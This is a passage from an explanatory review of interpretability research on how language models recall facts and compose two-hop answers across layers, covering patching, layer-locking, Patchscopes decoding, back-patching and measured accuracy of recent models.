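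They conclude that the attribute itself is fully available once the path ends. The locking experiment establishes only the weaker claim that the subject's own tokens need no more than the first few layers. It stops all further processing at "Angela Merkel", but every layer's attention heads and MLP sublayers still run at the last token. If one of those heads has weights that map features of Merkel to "German", the model will pass the test even if the frozen vector contains only those features.

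The rest of the prompt still depends on the subject's tokens afterwards. When Hochman and colleagues followed the path to its end and then replaced the subject's vectors with those of the other person, the model lost the right answer in over 99% of cases. In another test, they gave the finished vectors only to the later layers and the wrong person's vectors to all earlier layers. Llama recovered the answer in about 56% of cases and Qwen in 44%. In the remaining cases, the right answer must also depend on information that later tokens pick up before the subject's vectors are finished. About 15% of all paths needed correct information to leave the subject's tokens as early as layer 0, which the researchers had not expected and do not explain.

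They also used Patchscopes to try to recover the subject's full name from the vectors on each path. This worked at some step in only 12.9% of Llama's paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. A model can therefore recall a fact about Angela Merkel even when Patchscopes can't recover her name from any vector on the path. Similarly, when a two-hop prompt only implies "Spain", failing to decode "Spain" is weak evidence that the model never inferred it.

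### Alternative paths through deeper layers

The alternative paths matter for two-hop prompts because, as Biran and colleagues described, an implicit subject may become available only after the layers that could use it have run. For about four fifths of the prompts, Hochman and colleagues found another set of layers that also produces the answer and typically ends near the middle of the network, so the ability to process a subject isn't confined to the first few layers.

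The sets are also partly interchangeable. Joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other produced a new working path for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. Sometimes one layer of the early path had the same effect as several layers of the deeper one.

But how deep the alternative paths reach depends on the experiment. In a variant without Bill Gates, the skipped layers received the latest vector on the path for Merkel. The early paths hardly changed, but the alternative paths now ended on average at layer 17.73 of 32 in Llama and 20.87 of 36 in Qwen. Llama's use of layers 27 to 30 rose from 1–3% of paths to 9–15%. Hochman and colleagues suspect that the conflicting information in the original version forces the model to resolve it earlier. The number of steps was about the same in both versions, so it is probably a better measure of the computation required than the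 layer where the path ends.

It is also unclear whether a model ever uses these deeper paths without an intervention. Hochman and colleagues say the paths may be leftovers of training that play no part in a normal run. The paths also start from the tokens of a name in the prompt and run at that name's position. An implicit subject has no such tokens, so the model has to build its vector at another position, and these experiments don't show that the middle layers would enrich a vector for "Spain" built there. The paths make late enrichment possible in principle, but experiments on two-hop prompts are needed to test whether it happens.

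### What single neurons contribute

The redundancy extends to individual neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took up a problem that Nanda and colleagues had largely failed to solve in 2023. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as which inputs activate it, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

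Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong. This agrees with the earlier view that facts are spread over many units, and with the several sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found. But the neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model arrives at it.

In one of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention "John". The neuron helps the model produce both answers, but it would be odd to say that it stores either fact, since the two share only a name. It looks more like a late step that turns an already selected answer into a word.

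This weakens one kind of evidence for deep storage. Yu and colleagues cited MLP neurons in the upper layers of Llama2-7B that raise the probability of the correct answer, but the "John" neuron would score highly on such a measure for two unrelated facts. To show that a deep neuron holds a particular fact, an experimenter would need to show that it distinguishes that fact from others with the same answer.

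Shone and Dunlap also report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If so, the layers' outputs share a largely common format, which would help explain why one set of layers can substitute for another in the path experiments.

### The relation takes effect before the subject

The subject's tokens are ready early, and Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested when the model acts on them. Agarwal patched the last token's vector from one prompt into another to find when that vector is enough to change the answer. Geva and colleagues had already found, by blocking attention, that the relation reaches the last token before the subject does.

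Suppose the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France. There are two ways to choose the donor prompt:

- **Relation transfer.** The donor asks for the language of France. If patching changes the answer from "Paris" to "French", the vector at the last token already determines which relation the model applies.
- **Entity transfer.** The donor asks for the capital of Japan. If the answer changes to "Tokyo", the vector determines which subject the answer is about.

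Agarwal tested every other layer in four models and defined the onset as the first tested layer where patching succeeds in more than 40% of cases both at that layer and at the next one tested. The 40% threshold is arbitrary, so the table also shows the relation's onset at 50%. The subject's onset is the same at both thresholds.

| Model | Layers | Relation takes effect (40%) | Relation takes effect (50%) | Subject takes effect |
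|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 22 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 18 | 24 |

The subject takes effect after the relation in every model and at every threshold Agarwal tried, from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap depends on the threshold. The gap is 10 to 16 layers at the 40% threshold and only 4 to 10 at 50%, because the relation's onset moves to later layers. The subject's onset is much steadier and lies between 63% and 89% of the way up the model.

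In a further experiment, Agarwal patched the vector from a prompt about the language of Japan into the prompt about the capital of France. Patching in the middle layers usually produced "French", which combines the donor's relation with the receiver's subject, while patching in the late layers usually produced "Japanese", the donor's own answer. In each model, the result changed from one to the other within two layers of the subject's onset. Neither prompt has "French" as its answer, so the vector from the middle layers can't simply have carried a finished answer across.

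In the last few layers, by contrast, the transfer may just copy a finished answer. Donors from unrelated prompts also often imposed their own answers there. High rates of entity transfer in these layers are therefore little evidence of how the model arrived at "Tokyo". The layer where the effect begins is more informative.

Agarwal then compared patching at the subject's token with patching at the last token, using 83 prompt pairs. In the early and middle layers, replacing the subject's vector (for example, the one at "France" with the one at "Japan") changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while replacing the last token's vector did so in about 2.4%. In the late layers, patching the subject's token changed the answer in only 2% to 4% of cases, while patching the last token did so in 88% to 97%. The switch happened at layers 18 to 20 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20 to 22 in Llama-3-8B, 32 in Qwen2.5-3B,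 and 24 to 26 in Phi-2. The last token receives the subject information used for the answer around these layers, and after them it no longer depends on the subject's position.

Agarwal concludes from this that the routing happens late but the knowledge is not late. The claim about routing is well supported, but the claim about knowledge goes further than the experiment. Replacing "France" with "Japan" in the lowest layers is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so it would work even if the model had not yet looked up any capital. The comparison shows that the subject's identity is available from the start, but the model could look up "Tokyo" at either position and at any point before the answer appears.

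In Hochman and colleagues' locking experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the subject's tokens typically need no processing after about layer 5 of 32. In Llama-3-8B, which has the same number of layers, the subject begins to determine the last token's representation at layer 20. The models and prompts differ, but not enough to explain a 15-layer gap. A sufficient vector for the subject therefore seems to sit at the subject's own position for much of the network's depth before it determines the output.

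A named subject can thus be available in early layers but not determine the answer until later ones. So if the implicit subject of a two-hop prompt first affects the last token in layer 20 of 32, that alone is not evidence of a deeper lookup, because a named subject can also take effect that late. To show a difference, one would need evidence that the implicit subject takes effect later than a named one at the same position, or that it relies on different weights.

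These results have limits as evidence about factual recall. Agarwal used eight families of prompts, including past tenses, plurals and opposites as well as capitals, languages and chemical symbols. The subject's onset is averaged over all eight, and forming the plural of "cat" may not involve the same steps as recalling a capital. All four models are also small, and Agarwal leaves two-hop prompts to future work.

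### The handover in diffusion language models

A possible reason the subject takes effect late is that the models discussed so far process text only from left to right. Masked diffusion language models offer a comparison because they learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text and their attention runs in both directions.

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) adapted causal tracing to the diffusion models LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They masked only the object of a fact in the clean run, and both the subject and the object in the corrupted run. They then restored parts of the clean computation in the corrupted run and measured the share of the lost probability that returned, where 1 is full recovery.

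In LLaDA-8B, which has 32 layers, restoring layers 0 to 8 at the subject's tokens recovered 0.936. Restoring only the attention output of layer 0 and the MLP sublayers of layers 1 to 8 recovered about the same amount, 0.943. The attention output alone recovered 0.238, and the MLP sublayers alone recovered 0.781. No single MLP sublayer recovered more than about 0.03, so here too the lookup is spread over several layers.

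Guo and colleagues tested what the attention in layer 0 contributes by restricting what the subject's tokens could attend to in that layer. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the words of the relation, 84% of this attention's effect remained, compared with 21% when they could attend only to one another. The model thus combines the subject and relation at the subject's position in layer 0, and the early MLP sublayers process the result. According to Geva and colleagues, left-to-right models combine the two only at the last token.

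Even so, the result stays at the subject's position for most of the network. In a comparison over 194 facts, restoring the subject's vector in any layer from about 1 to 24 recovered between 0.7 and 0.9, while restoring the vector at the mask token, where the answer appears, recovered almost nothing. The roles switched between layers 25 and 28, after which the mask token had the larger effect.

The tracing also showed a second peak at the subject's tokens, in layers 18 to 25. To test whether this was a second, deeper lookup, Guo and colleagues restored one group of layers while keeping the other corrupted. Restoring the late group worked equally well with the early group kept corrupted, because the restored vectors already contained the necessary information. Restoring the early group recovered 0.946 by itself but only 0.019 with the late group kept corrupted. The late layers therefore carry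 forward what the early ones produced. A peak in deep layers need not mean that the model retrieves anything there, and the same could hold for deep peaks in two-hop experiments.

Dream-7B showed the same general pattern over 432 facts, with the mask token gaining influence only in the last few layers. LLaDA-8B also showed the pattern when the researchers hid the subject and left the object visible. Early processing then took place at the object's tokens, and the masked subject became the main influence near the end.

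These models combine the subject with the relation in layer 0, but the handover still comes late. A late handover therefore doesn't require left-to-right reading. Left-to-right reading could still contribute to one in ordinary language models, which differ from diffusion models in training as well as attention.

### Facts that change with the year

Many facts depend on a further condition, so a model that has recognized the subject and the relation must still choose between possible answers. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should continue with "Real Madrid" if the prompt begins with "In 2010" and with "Juventus" if it begins with "In 2020". Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used such prompts to trace how the year, which they call the anchor, affects the answer. They studied four models with seven or eight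 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and DeepSeek families, and kept only facts that a model got right for at least two years with different answers.

Niwa and colleagues first stopped different parts of the prompt from attending to the year. Blocking the subject's tokens in the early to middle layers made the right answer less probable, as did blocking the last token from the middle layers onward. Blocking the words of the relation had little effect. The year therefore enters the computation at two places, the subject's tokens and the last token, which they describe as two routes.

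In the subject-mediated route, information about the year reaches the tokens of "Cristiano Ronaldo" and changes their vector. The researchers tested this by taking the vector at the last subject token from the 2020 prompt and inserting it into the 2010 prompt. The logit of "Juventus" rose and that of "Real Madrid" fell, while those of the player's other teams changed little. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. A general "2020" component, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of it was specific to the person.

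In this experiment, the subject's vector already favours one team over another before the last token attends to it, so it is more than a collection of facts about Ronaldo. The relation still influences which attention heads read the vector. Niwa and colleagues identified the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most when they swapped the relation. Removing what these heads read from the last subject token changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for randomly chosen heads with similar contributions.

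In the direct route, the last token attends directly to the year. To isolate this signal, the researchers took the 2010 prompt and added to its last token only the difference that attention to "2020" would have made. This recovered between 37% and about half of the gap between the two answers. When they kept the MLP sublayers at the last token from responding to the change, the recovery fell to 1% or less. The MLP sublayers therefore turned the year supplied by attention into a preference for a team.

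This result is some of the better evidence that deep MLP sublayers do fact-specific work when the prompt names the subject. Unlike in the experiments of Chughtai and colleagues, the MLP sublayers at the last token favoured the correct answer, and the model's output depended on this. But the intervention covered the MLP sublayers of all layers at once, so the finding that the preference arises in the upper layers rests on a separate, observational measurement of what each sublayer adds to the two logits. Both teams may also have already been present at the last token, having come from the subject's vector, with the MLP sublayers only raising one above the other.

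To compare the routes, Niwa and colleagues allowed only the subject's tokens, only the last token, or both to read the year. For each case they calculated the gain, meaning how much further the correct answer's logit rose above that of a competing one than when no later token could read the year. If the routes simply add up, then

G_subject + G_direct = G_both

The two sides differed by less than 5% in three models and by 7% in the DeepSeek model. Of the prompts that benefited from at least one route, 73% to 82% benefited from each route separately. Together, the two routes supplied 69% to 90% of the gain achieved when every token could read the year, so other tokens also carry some of the information.

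The balance between the two routes depends heavily on the relation. For political and other positions held, the subject-mediated route supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain. For sports team membership it supplied only 20% to 46%, and the direct route supplied the rest. A claim that named subjects lead to shallow recall would therefore fit positions held better than team membership, even with the same models and prompt format.

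Niwa and colleagues tested only English prompts in which the year comes first. If the year came after the name, the model would have to make the choice at a later token, as it must in "Mozart's mother is".

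## How often models answer correctly when the subject is only implied

To find out where a model recalls facts about an implicit subject, researchers need prompts on which the model infers that subject. Such prompts were scarce for years because models often failed two-hop questions when they didn't write out the intermediate step, and some of their correct answers didn't depend on the implicit subject.

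### The compositionality gap

A model can fail a two-hop question simply because it does not know one of the two facts. To separate missing knowledge from a failure to combine facts, Ofir Press and colleagues defined the compositionality gap in 2022. It counts only the questions for which the model gets both single-hop facts right, and gives the share of these on which it gets the two-hop answer wrong:

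gap = (both facts right, two-hop answer wrong) / (both facts right)

The results below are for an invented model.

| Two-hop question | First fact | Second fact | Two-hop answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the country where Picasso holds citizenship | right | right | right |
| Birth year of the director of *Jaws* | right | right | right |
| Currency of the country where the Colosseum stands | right | right | right |
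| Spouse of the performer of "Imagine" | right | right | wrong |
| Birthplace of the author of *Dracula* | right | right | wrong |
| Mother of the singer of "Superstition" | right | wrong | wrong |
| Founder of the record label of The Centurians | wrong | right | right |

The model answers four of the seven two-hop questions correctly, or 57%. It recalls both facts behind each of the first five but fails on two of those questions, so its compositionality gap is 2/5, or 40%. The gap excludes the "Superstition" question because the model can't name Stevie Wonder's mother. It also excludes the Centurians question because the model can't name the label, so its correct answer there looks like a guess.

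Each model's gap is measured on a different set of questions, so gaps are hard to compare between models. If a later version of this model learned the name of Stevie Wonder's mother but still failed the two-hop question, its gap would rise to 3/6, or 50%, even though it had not become worse at anything. Press and colleagues found that larger models improved faster on single-hop questions than on multi-hop ones, so the gap did not shrink with size. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes the gap as persistent, but adds that later studies found that the failures vary between domains and settings.

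### Right answers that skip the implicit subject

A model may answer questions with implicit subjects almost as accurately as those with explicit subjects without inferring the implicit ones. For example, a model might be asked, "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The implicit subject is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and a model that has often seen her name next to "United States" may give that answer without working out the year. Tracing the answer through the layers would then show where the model links Johansson to the United States, not where it stores the host of the 1984 Games.

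The two deletions that Biran and colleagues used as filters detect different shortcuts. If a model still answers correctly without the source entity, it is probably producing an answer that is common for that kind of question. If it still answers "Yoko Ono" without the first relation, the song's title alone is enough to produce her name. Neither deletion detects a model that has memorized the complete two-hop fact, for instance from an article that mentions the wife of the performer of "Imagine", because the model may recall that fact only when given the whole prompt.

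A stricter control is to choose source entities and answers that are unlikely to occur together in training text. Researchers can check this by searching public text collections or using a substitute such as Wikidata. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) excludes every chain of facts in which two non-adjacent entities are directly linked in Wikidata. This removes the most obvious associations, but two entities can appear together on many web pages without a Wikidata link. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) notes that filtering documents at the scale of a pretraining corpus is hard, and concludes that the role of memorization remains uncertain for questions about real facts.

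### Accuracy depends on the type of implicit subject

In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of each hop separately and did not measure accuracy. They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 prompts of 52 types.

For the first hop, the researchers changed a description such as "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" and used the logit lens to check whether the start of Stevie Wonder's name became more probable. At the best layer, it did in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance. For the second hop, they shifted the internal vector in the direction that makes the name more probable and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, they did in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest.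 Both effects occurred together in at most 46% of cases in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance.

Larger models got better at the first hop but not at the second, and Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why the compositionality gap does not shrink. These percentages show only the direction of a change, not its size. A model can show signs of both hops and still answer incorrectly, or reach the correct answer by some other route.

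The averages also combine types of question with very different success rates. When the prompt identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, the first hop succeeded in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types passed a threshold of 64% for both hops together (80% × 80%).

In a follow-up, Yang and several of the same colleagues measured accuracy on questions whose source entity and answer do not appear together in the text collections they searched. They counted only questions for which a model knew both facts. The best models answered about 80% correctly when the implicit subject was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. One possible explanation is that many texts mention Spain's capital, currency or king, whereas few sentences have 1984 as their subject. The implicit subject of the Picasso prompt is a country,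 the easier case, so conclusions about layers that are based on countries may not carry over to people or years.

### Facts that a model learned separately

Researchers can rule out memorized answers by using invented facts. Balesni and colleagues wrote 693 pairs of facts about fictional people, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts.

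For 450 of the pairs, the training text also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, to show the models what to do. For the other 243, it included only the two facts, and the models were tested on the two-hop questions for those pairs. All four models recalled the single facts, and they usually answered the two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

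Balesni and colleagues point out that the order in which the layers store the two facts would not by itself reduce accuracy to zero if facts were spread evenly over the layers. About half the pairs would then be in the right order by chance, so accuracy would be around 50%. Biran and colleagues had argued that storage order could explain such failures with real facts.

They also tried to impose the right order by allowing only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B to change while it learned the first facts, and only layers 12 to 24 while it learned the second facts. The two-hop answers stayed close to chance. A suitable order of layers therefore does not seem to be enough for two-hop recall, although training in stages also made the model worse at recalling the single facts, which weakens the evidence.

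Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model's first lookup produces a name in a different format from the one its second lookup needs. Training on the fact that Russ's spouse is Hay teaches the model to build a vector that makes it output "Hay". Training on Hay's birthplace teaches it to start from the vector that "Hay" produces as input. Nothing in the training forces these two vectors to be alike, so the second lookup may fail when it starts from the first lookup's result. In a further experiment, they trained the model to make "Hay" readable in layer 10 of 32, at the end of the words that describe her. The model learned to do this for the people in its training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment could not test whether a readable "Hay" would have helped.

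The same models did better under other conditions. Llama 3 8B answered some of the two-hop questions when both facts about a couple had always appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of two-hop recall, because such a document lets the model link Russ directly to Showing. Placing facts about ten unrelated couples between the two facts brought accuracy back down to chance.

Better evidence comes from questions that combine an invented fact with a real one. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator. No training text connects her with that person, so the model can't answer reliably without using Scala. It answered about 20% of such questions on average. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, which suggests a success rate of roughly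 30% where it knew both. Llama 3 8B can therefore infer a subject and use it within a single run, though not often. Why it succeeds with one real fact and fails with two invented ones is still unexplained. (In the controlled pretraining runs of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), no model of up to eight billion parameters reliably beat guessing on even a very simple two-hop question.)

Balesni and colleagues also tested models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Qwen families on Biran and colleagues' real-world questions, with both deletion filters applied. Many scored zero in most question categories when they had to answer immediately. The gap in accuracy between answering immediately and reasoning in writing first appeared to narrow with scale, although better memorization of real facts could produce the same trend.

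### Models of late 2025 and 2026

Newer models do much better. Detkov and colleagues tested open-weight models with written reasoning switched off, on chains of one to six facts from Wikidata. As when measuring the compositionality gap, they used a chain only if the model knew every fact in it. Large models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly, a gap of 36% to 63%. The models answered at most 12% of questions with four or more hops correctly.

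When the prompt stated the facts, the same three models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions. This version used invented names for the entities and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations, so the models had to follow the right chain from its start. They can clearly carry out two dependent steps in one run, but they have difficulty recalling both facts from their weights.

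Layer order could be the reason, because attention can reach a fact in the prompt from any layer, even if the model identifies the implicit subject in a late layer. The comparison doesn't prove this, since the format mismatch that Balesni and colleagues describe would also affect only facts recalled from memory.

Closed models' accuracy has risen quickly. The figures below are for questions that link facts mostly through numbers, such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died?" Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

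| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

All three models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off written reasoning, so any response with visible reasoning was counted as wrong. Some of the responses counted as correct may still have used hidden reasoning.

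The figures for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts in which the numbers from 1 to 300 follow the question. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop accuracy was 46% and Claude Opus 4's was 17%. The filler contains no information about the question. It adds no layers, so the longest possible chain of steps stays the same, but it gives the model more positions at which to process the question before answering. Perhaps at some of these positions the model identifies the implicit subject in an early enough layer, even when it would not at the last word of the question.

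OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, can follow longer chains. One question asks for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as a certain grain. The prompt identifies the grain only as the one used to brew a country's national drink, and the country only by its flag. Without any written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra gave the right surname in all 20 attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so once. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts of this kind. The questions were new and unusual, so the model probably hadn't memorized whole answers, but 24 handpicked prompts don't give a general accuracy rate.

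Better text prediction and changes in architecture both have some support as explanations for the improvement. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text more accurately, and that some changes in architecture also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.

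A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once. If the reports are right, this would matter a great deal for two-hop recall, because a model that identified Spain late in its first pass could still look up Madrid in an early layer on the second. A layer also could not be called simply "shallow" or "deep", because the same weights would run both early and late in the computation.

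Only the companies can check this by tracing recall through the layers, because the method requires access to a model's internal vectors. Nearly all the evidence about layers therefore comes from much smaller open models, such as GPT-J and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen. Exceptions include a 2025 Anthropic analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found both genuine two-hop routes and shortcuts in the same model. The small models fail on many two-hop prompts, and experiments that trace correct answers can use only the prompts the models get right. This selection may favour implicit subjects that a model can identify unusually early, as well as any shortcuts that the filters missed.

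## Decoding the implied subject from hidden states

If a model infers "John Lennon" as a step between "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono", his name may be decodable somewhere in its hidden states. Researchers have searched for such implicit subjects, mostly with Patchscopes, and recorded the layer and token where each one first appears. Much of this work supports the hop-by-hop account, in which the model finds the implicit subject in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. But whether the subject appears before the answer depends on which tokens researchers compare, and decoding a name doesn't show that the model uses it.

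### Where John Lennon and Yoko Ono first appear

Biran and colleagues studied six models on queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". After filtering out shortcuts, they made two sets of queries for each model. In one set, the model correctly answers both the two-hop query and its first hop ("The performer of Imagine is"). In the other, it correctly answers each hop on its own but fails on the two-hop query. They examined the vectors at "Imagine", the last subject token, and at "is", the last token.

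Each vector was decoded with Patchscopes by inserting it at the end of a prompt that describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in a few words each. The model then wrote three continuations, and the vector counted as encoding John Lennon if any of them was about him.

Biran and colleagues repeated this, taking the vector from every possible layer and inserting it into every possible layer. In a 40-layer model, each recorded vector therefore had about 120 chances to produce the name. The table shows how often they decoded each entity for correctly answered queries and the average layer at which it first appeared.

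| Model (layers) | Implicit subject at the last subject token | Implicit subject at the last token | Answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
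| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In every model, the implicit subject appears at "Imagine" in an earlier layer, on average, than the answer appears at "is". The gap is about nine layers in LLaMA 2 13B and four in LLaMA 3 70B. Biran and colleagues conclude that the model first infers John Lennon at "Imagine", then passes this information to the last token, and looks up his spouse there in the middle and upper layers. (Zhang and colleagues found the same order with the logit lens.)

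At the last token alone, however, the implicit subject appears later, on average, than the answer in LLaMA 2 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and LLaMA 3 70B. This order would be odd if the model had to move "John Lennon" to the last token before looking up "Yoko Ono" there. The second lookup may sometimes happen at "Imagine", which comes after both relations, with attention then carrying "Yoko Ono" straight to the end of the prompt.

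But these averages cover different queries, because each includes only the queries where decoding succeeded. For LLaMA 2 13B, the implicit subject's average at the last token comes from 34% of the queries and the answer's average from 71%. The two groups might share as few as 5% of the queries, so the table can't show that the answer came first in any particular query. The comparison that favours the hop-by-hop account has the same weakness, since its two averages come from 49% and 71% of the queries.

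The layer where the second lookup appears to happen also depends on the tool. Biran and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each sublayer at the last token and noted which sublayer first ranked the predicted token highest. In LLaMA 2 13B, it was an MLP sublayer in 68.5% of correctly answered queries, at layer 33 of 40 on average, and an attention sublayer in 28.8%. In LLaMA 3 70B, the MLP average was layer 68 of 80. Patchscopes had recovered the answer 16 layers earlier in the smaller model and 37 layers earlier in the larger one. "Yoko Ono" may thus be recoverable from the vector long before any sublayer ranks it as the most likely next word.

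### Why an implicit subject can come too late

Biran and colleagues suspect that models fail on two-hop queries because the first lookup finishes too late. If it ends at layer 9 of 32, for example, the second lookup can use only facts that layers 10 to 32 are able to retrieve:

```
  Layers 1 to 9                    Layers 10 to 32
+--------------------------------+--------------------------------+
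| "performer of Imagine"         | "spouse of John Lennon"        |
|   -> John Lennon (by layer 9)  |   -> Yoko Ono                  |
|                                |                                |
| Spouse fact in layer 5:        | Spouse fact in layer 14:       |
| already run, out of reach      | still to run, within reach     |
+--------------------------------+--------------------------------+
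```

The argument assumes that early layers can retrieve some facts that later layers cannot, because a late first lookup would do no harm if layers 10 to 32 could retrieve everything. Models answer some two-hop queries without shortcuts, so the later layers must be able to retrieve some facts. The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found suggest that the middle layers can often process a subject too. But the later John Lennon appears in the hidden states, the fewer layers remain that could retrieve his spouse.

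If this is why models fail, the implicit subject should appear at a later layer in failed queries than in correct ones. At the last subject token, it did so in four of the six models, which weakly supports the argument. In LLaMA 3 8B, the average layer rose from 8.9 for correct queries to 11.9 for failed ones, and in LLaMA 3 70B it rose from 27.1 to 29.2. The increases were smaller in LLaMA 2 7B and Pythia 12B, and the average fell slightly in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

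Biran and colleagues also report that in failed queries, information tends to leave the source entity before the model has finished inferring the implicit subject. They tested this partly by stopping the last token from attending to "Imagine" in seven neighbouring layers at a time. They counted this as having an effect on a correct query if the model lost the right answer, and on a failed query if the generated text changed at all. The easier criterion for failed queries could by itself make the information seem to leave earlier in them.

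### Back-patching

A more direct test, back-patching, passes a later layer's output through the earlier layers again. Biran and colleagues record the vector at a token after a later layer, then rerun the same prompt and insert that vector at the same token in an earlier layer. The run then continues normally. If a representation of John Lennon first appears at layer 20 and the fact about his spouse is in layer 6, inserting the layer-20 vector before layer 6 allows the model to use that fact.

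They tried back-patching on the failed queries and counted a query as repaired if any pair of layers led to the right answer. Patching at the last subject token repaired 32% of the failures in LLaMA 2 13B, 57% in LLaMA 3 70B and 66% in Pythia 6.9B, the highest rate in the study. Patching at the last token repaired 36%, 58% and 56% in the same models. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at the last token worked best when they moved a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones, which we would expect if the second lookup had started too late.

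These rates are upper bounds on what the method could achieve in practice, because the best pair of layers was known only after checking the answers. A 40-layer model has 780 pairs in which the vector moves to an earlier layer. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, about 54% of the failures would count as repaired. This is not an estimate of the actual error, since real pairs are not independent and their chance of accidental success is unknown, but it shows why the experiment needs a control. Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching preserved 100% of the answers that were already correct, but that requires only one pair per query that leaves the answer correct.

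Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, added such a control by also inserting vectors from a different prompt with a different answer. The 36-layer model SmolLM3-3B had to name the weekday after two successive shifts. Serval tried 78 pairs of layers and retested the best two. Moving the vector from layer 16 to layer 13 beat the control by 3 to 9 percentage points in all four tests. Moving it from layer 19 to layer 10 beat the control by 9 points in one test and made almost no difference in the other three. Serval concludes that back-patching effects of this size don't reliably show where a model computes the second hop. Weekday arithmetic may work differently from factual recall, but the result is a reason for caution about rates obtained without a control.

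The benefit is also much smaller when researchers choose the layers beforehand. In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) always moved vectors from layer 15 to layer 8 of LLaMA 2 7B and trained a classifier to choose the tokens. On 1,024 two-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset, accuracy rose from 18.45% to 23.63%, compared with 27.44% when the model wrote out its reasoning. The net gain was about 6% of the questions the model had originally failed. On Biran and colleagues' queries, using the best pair of layers for each query corrected 41% to 42% of the same model's failures. The comparison is loose because the MuSiQue failures include questions for which the model lacks one of the facts. Jan and colleagues also appear to have trained the classifier on the questions they used to test it, so even the smaller gain could be too optimistic.

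A successful repair also doesn't show what the moved vector contained. A vector from the upper layers at "is" might carry "John Lennon", which early layers can then look up. Or it might carry a weak trace of "Yoko Ono" that grows stronger as it passes through more layers. Back-patching can't distinguish these cases because the implicit subject and the answer both come from the same query.

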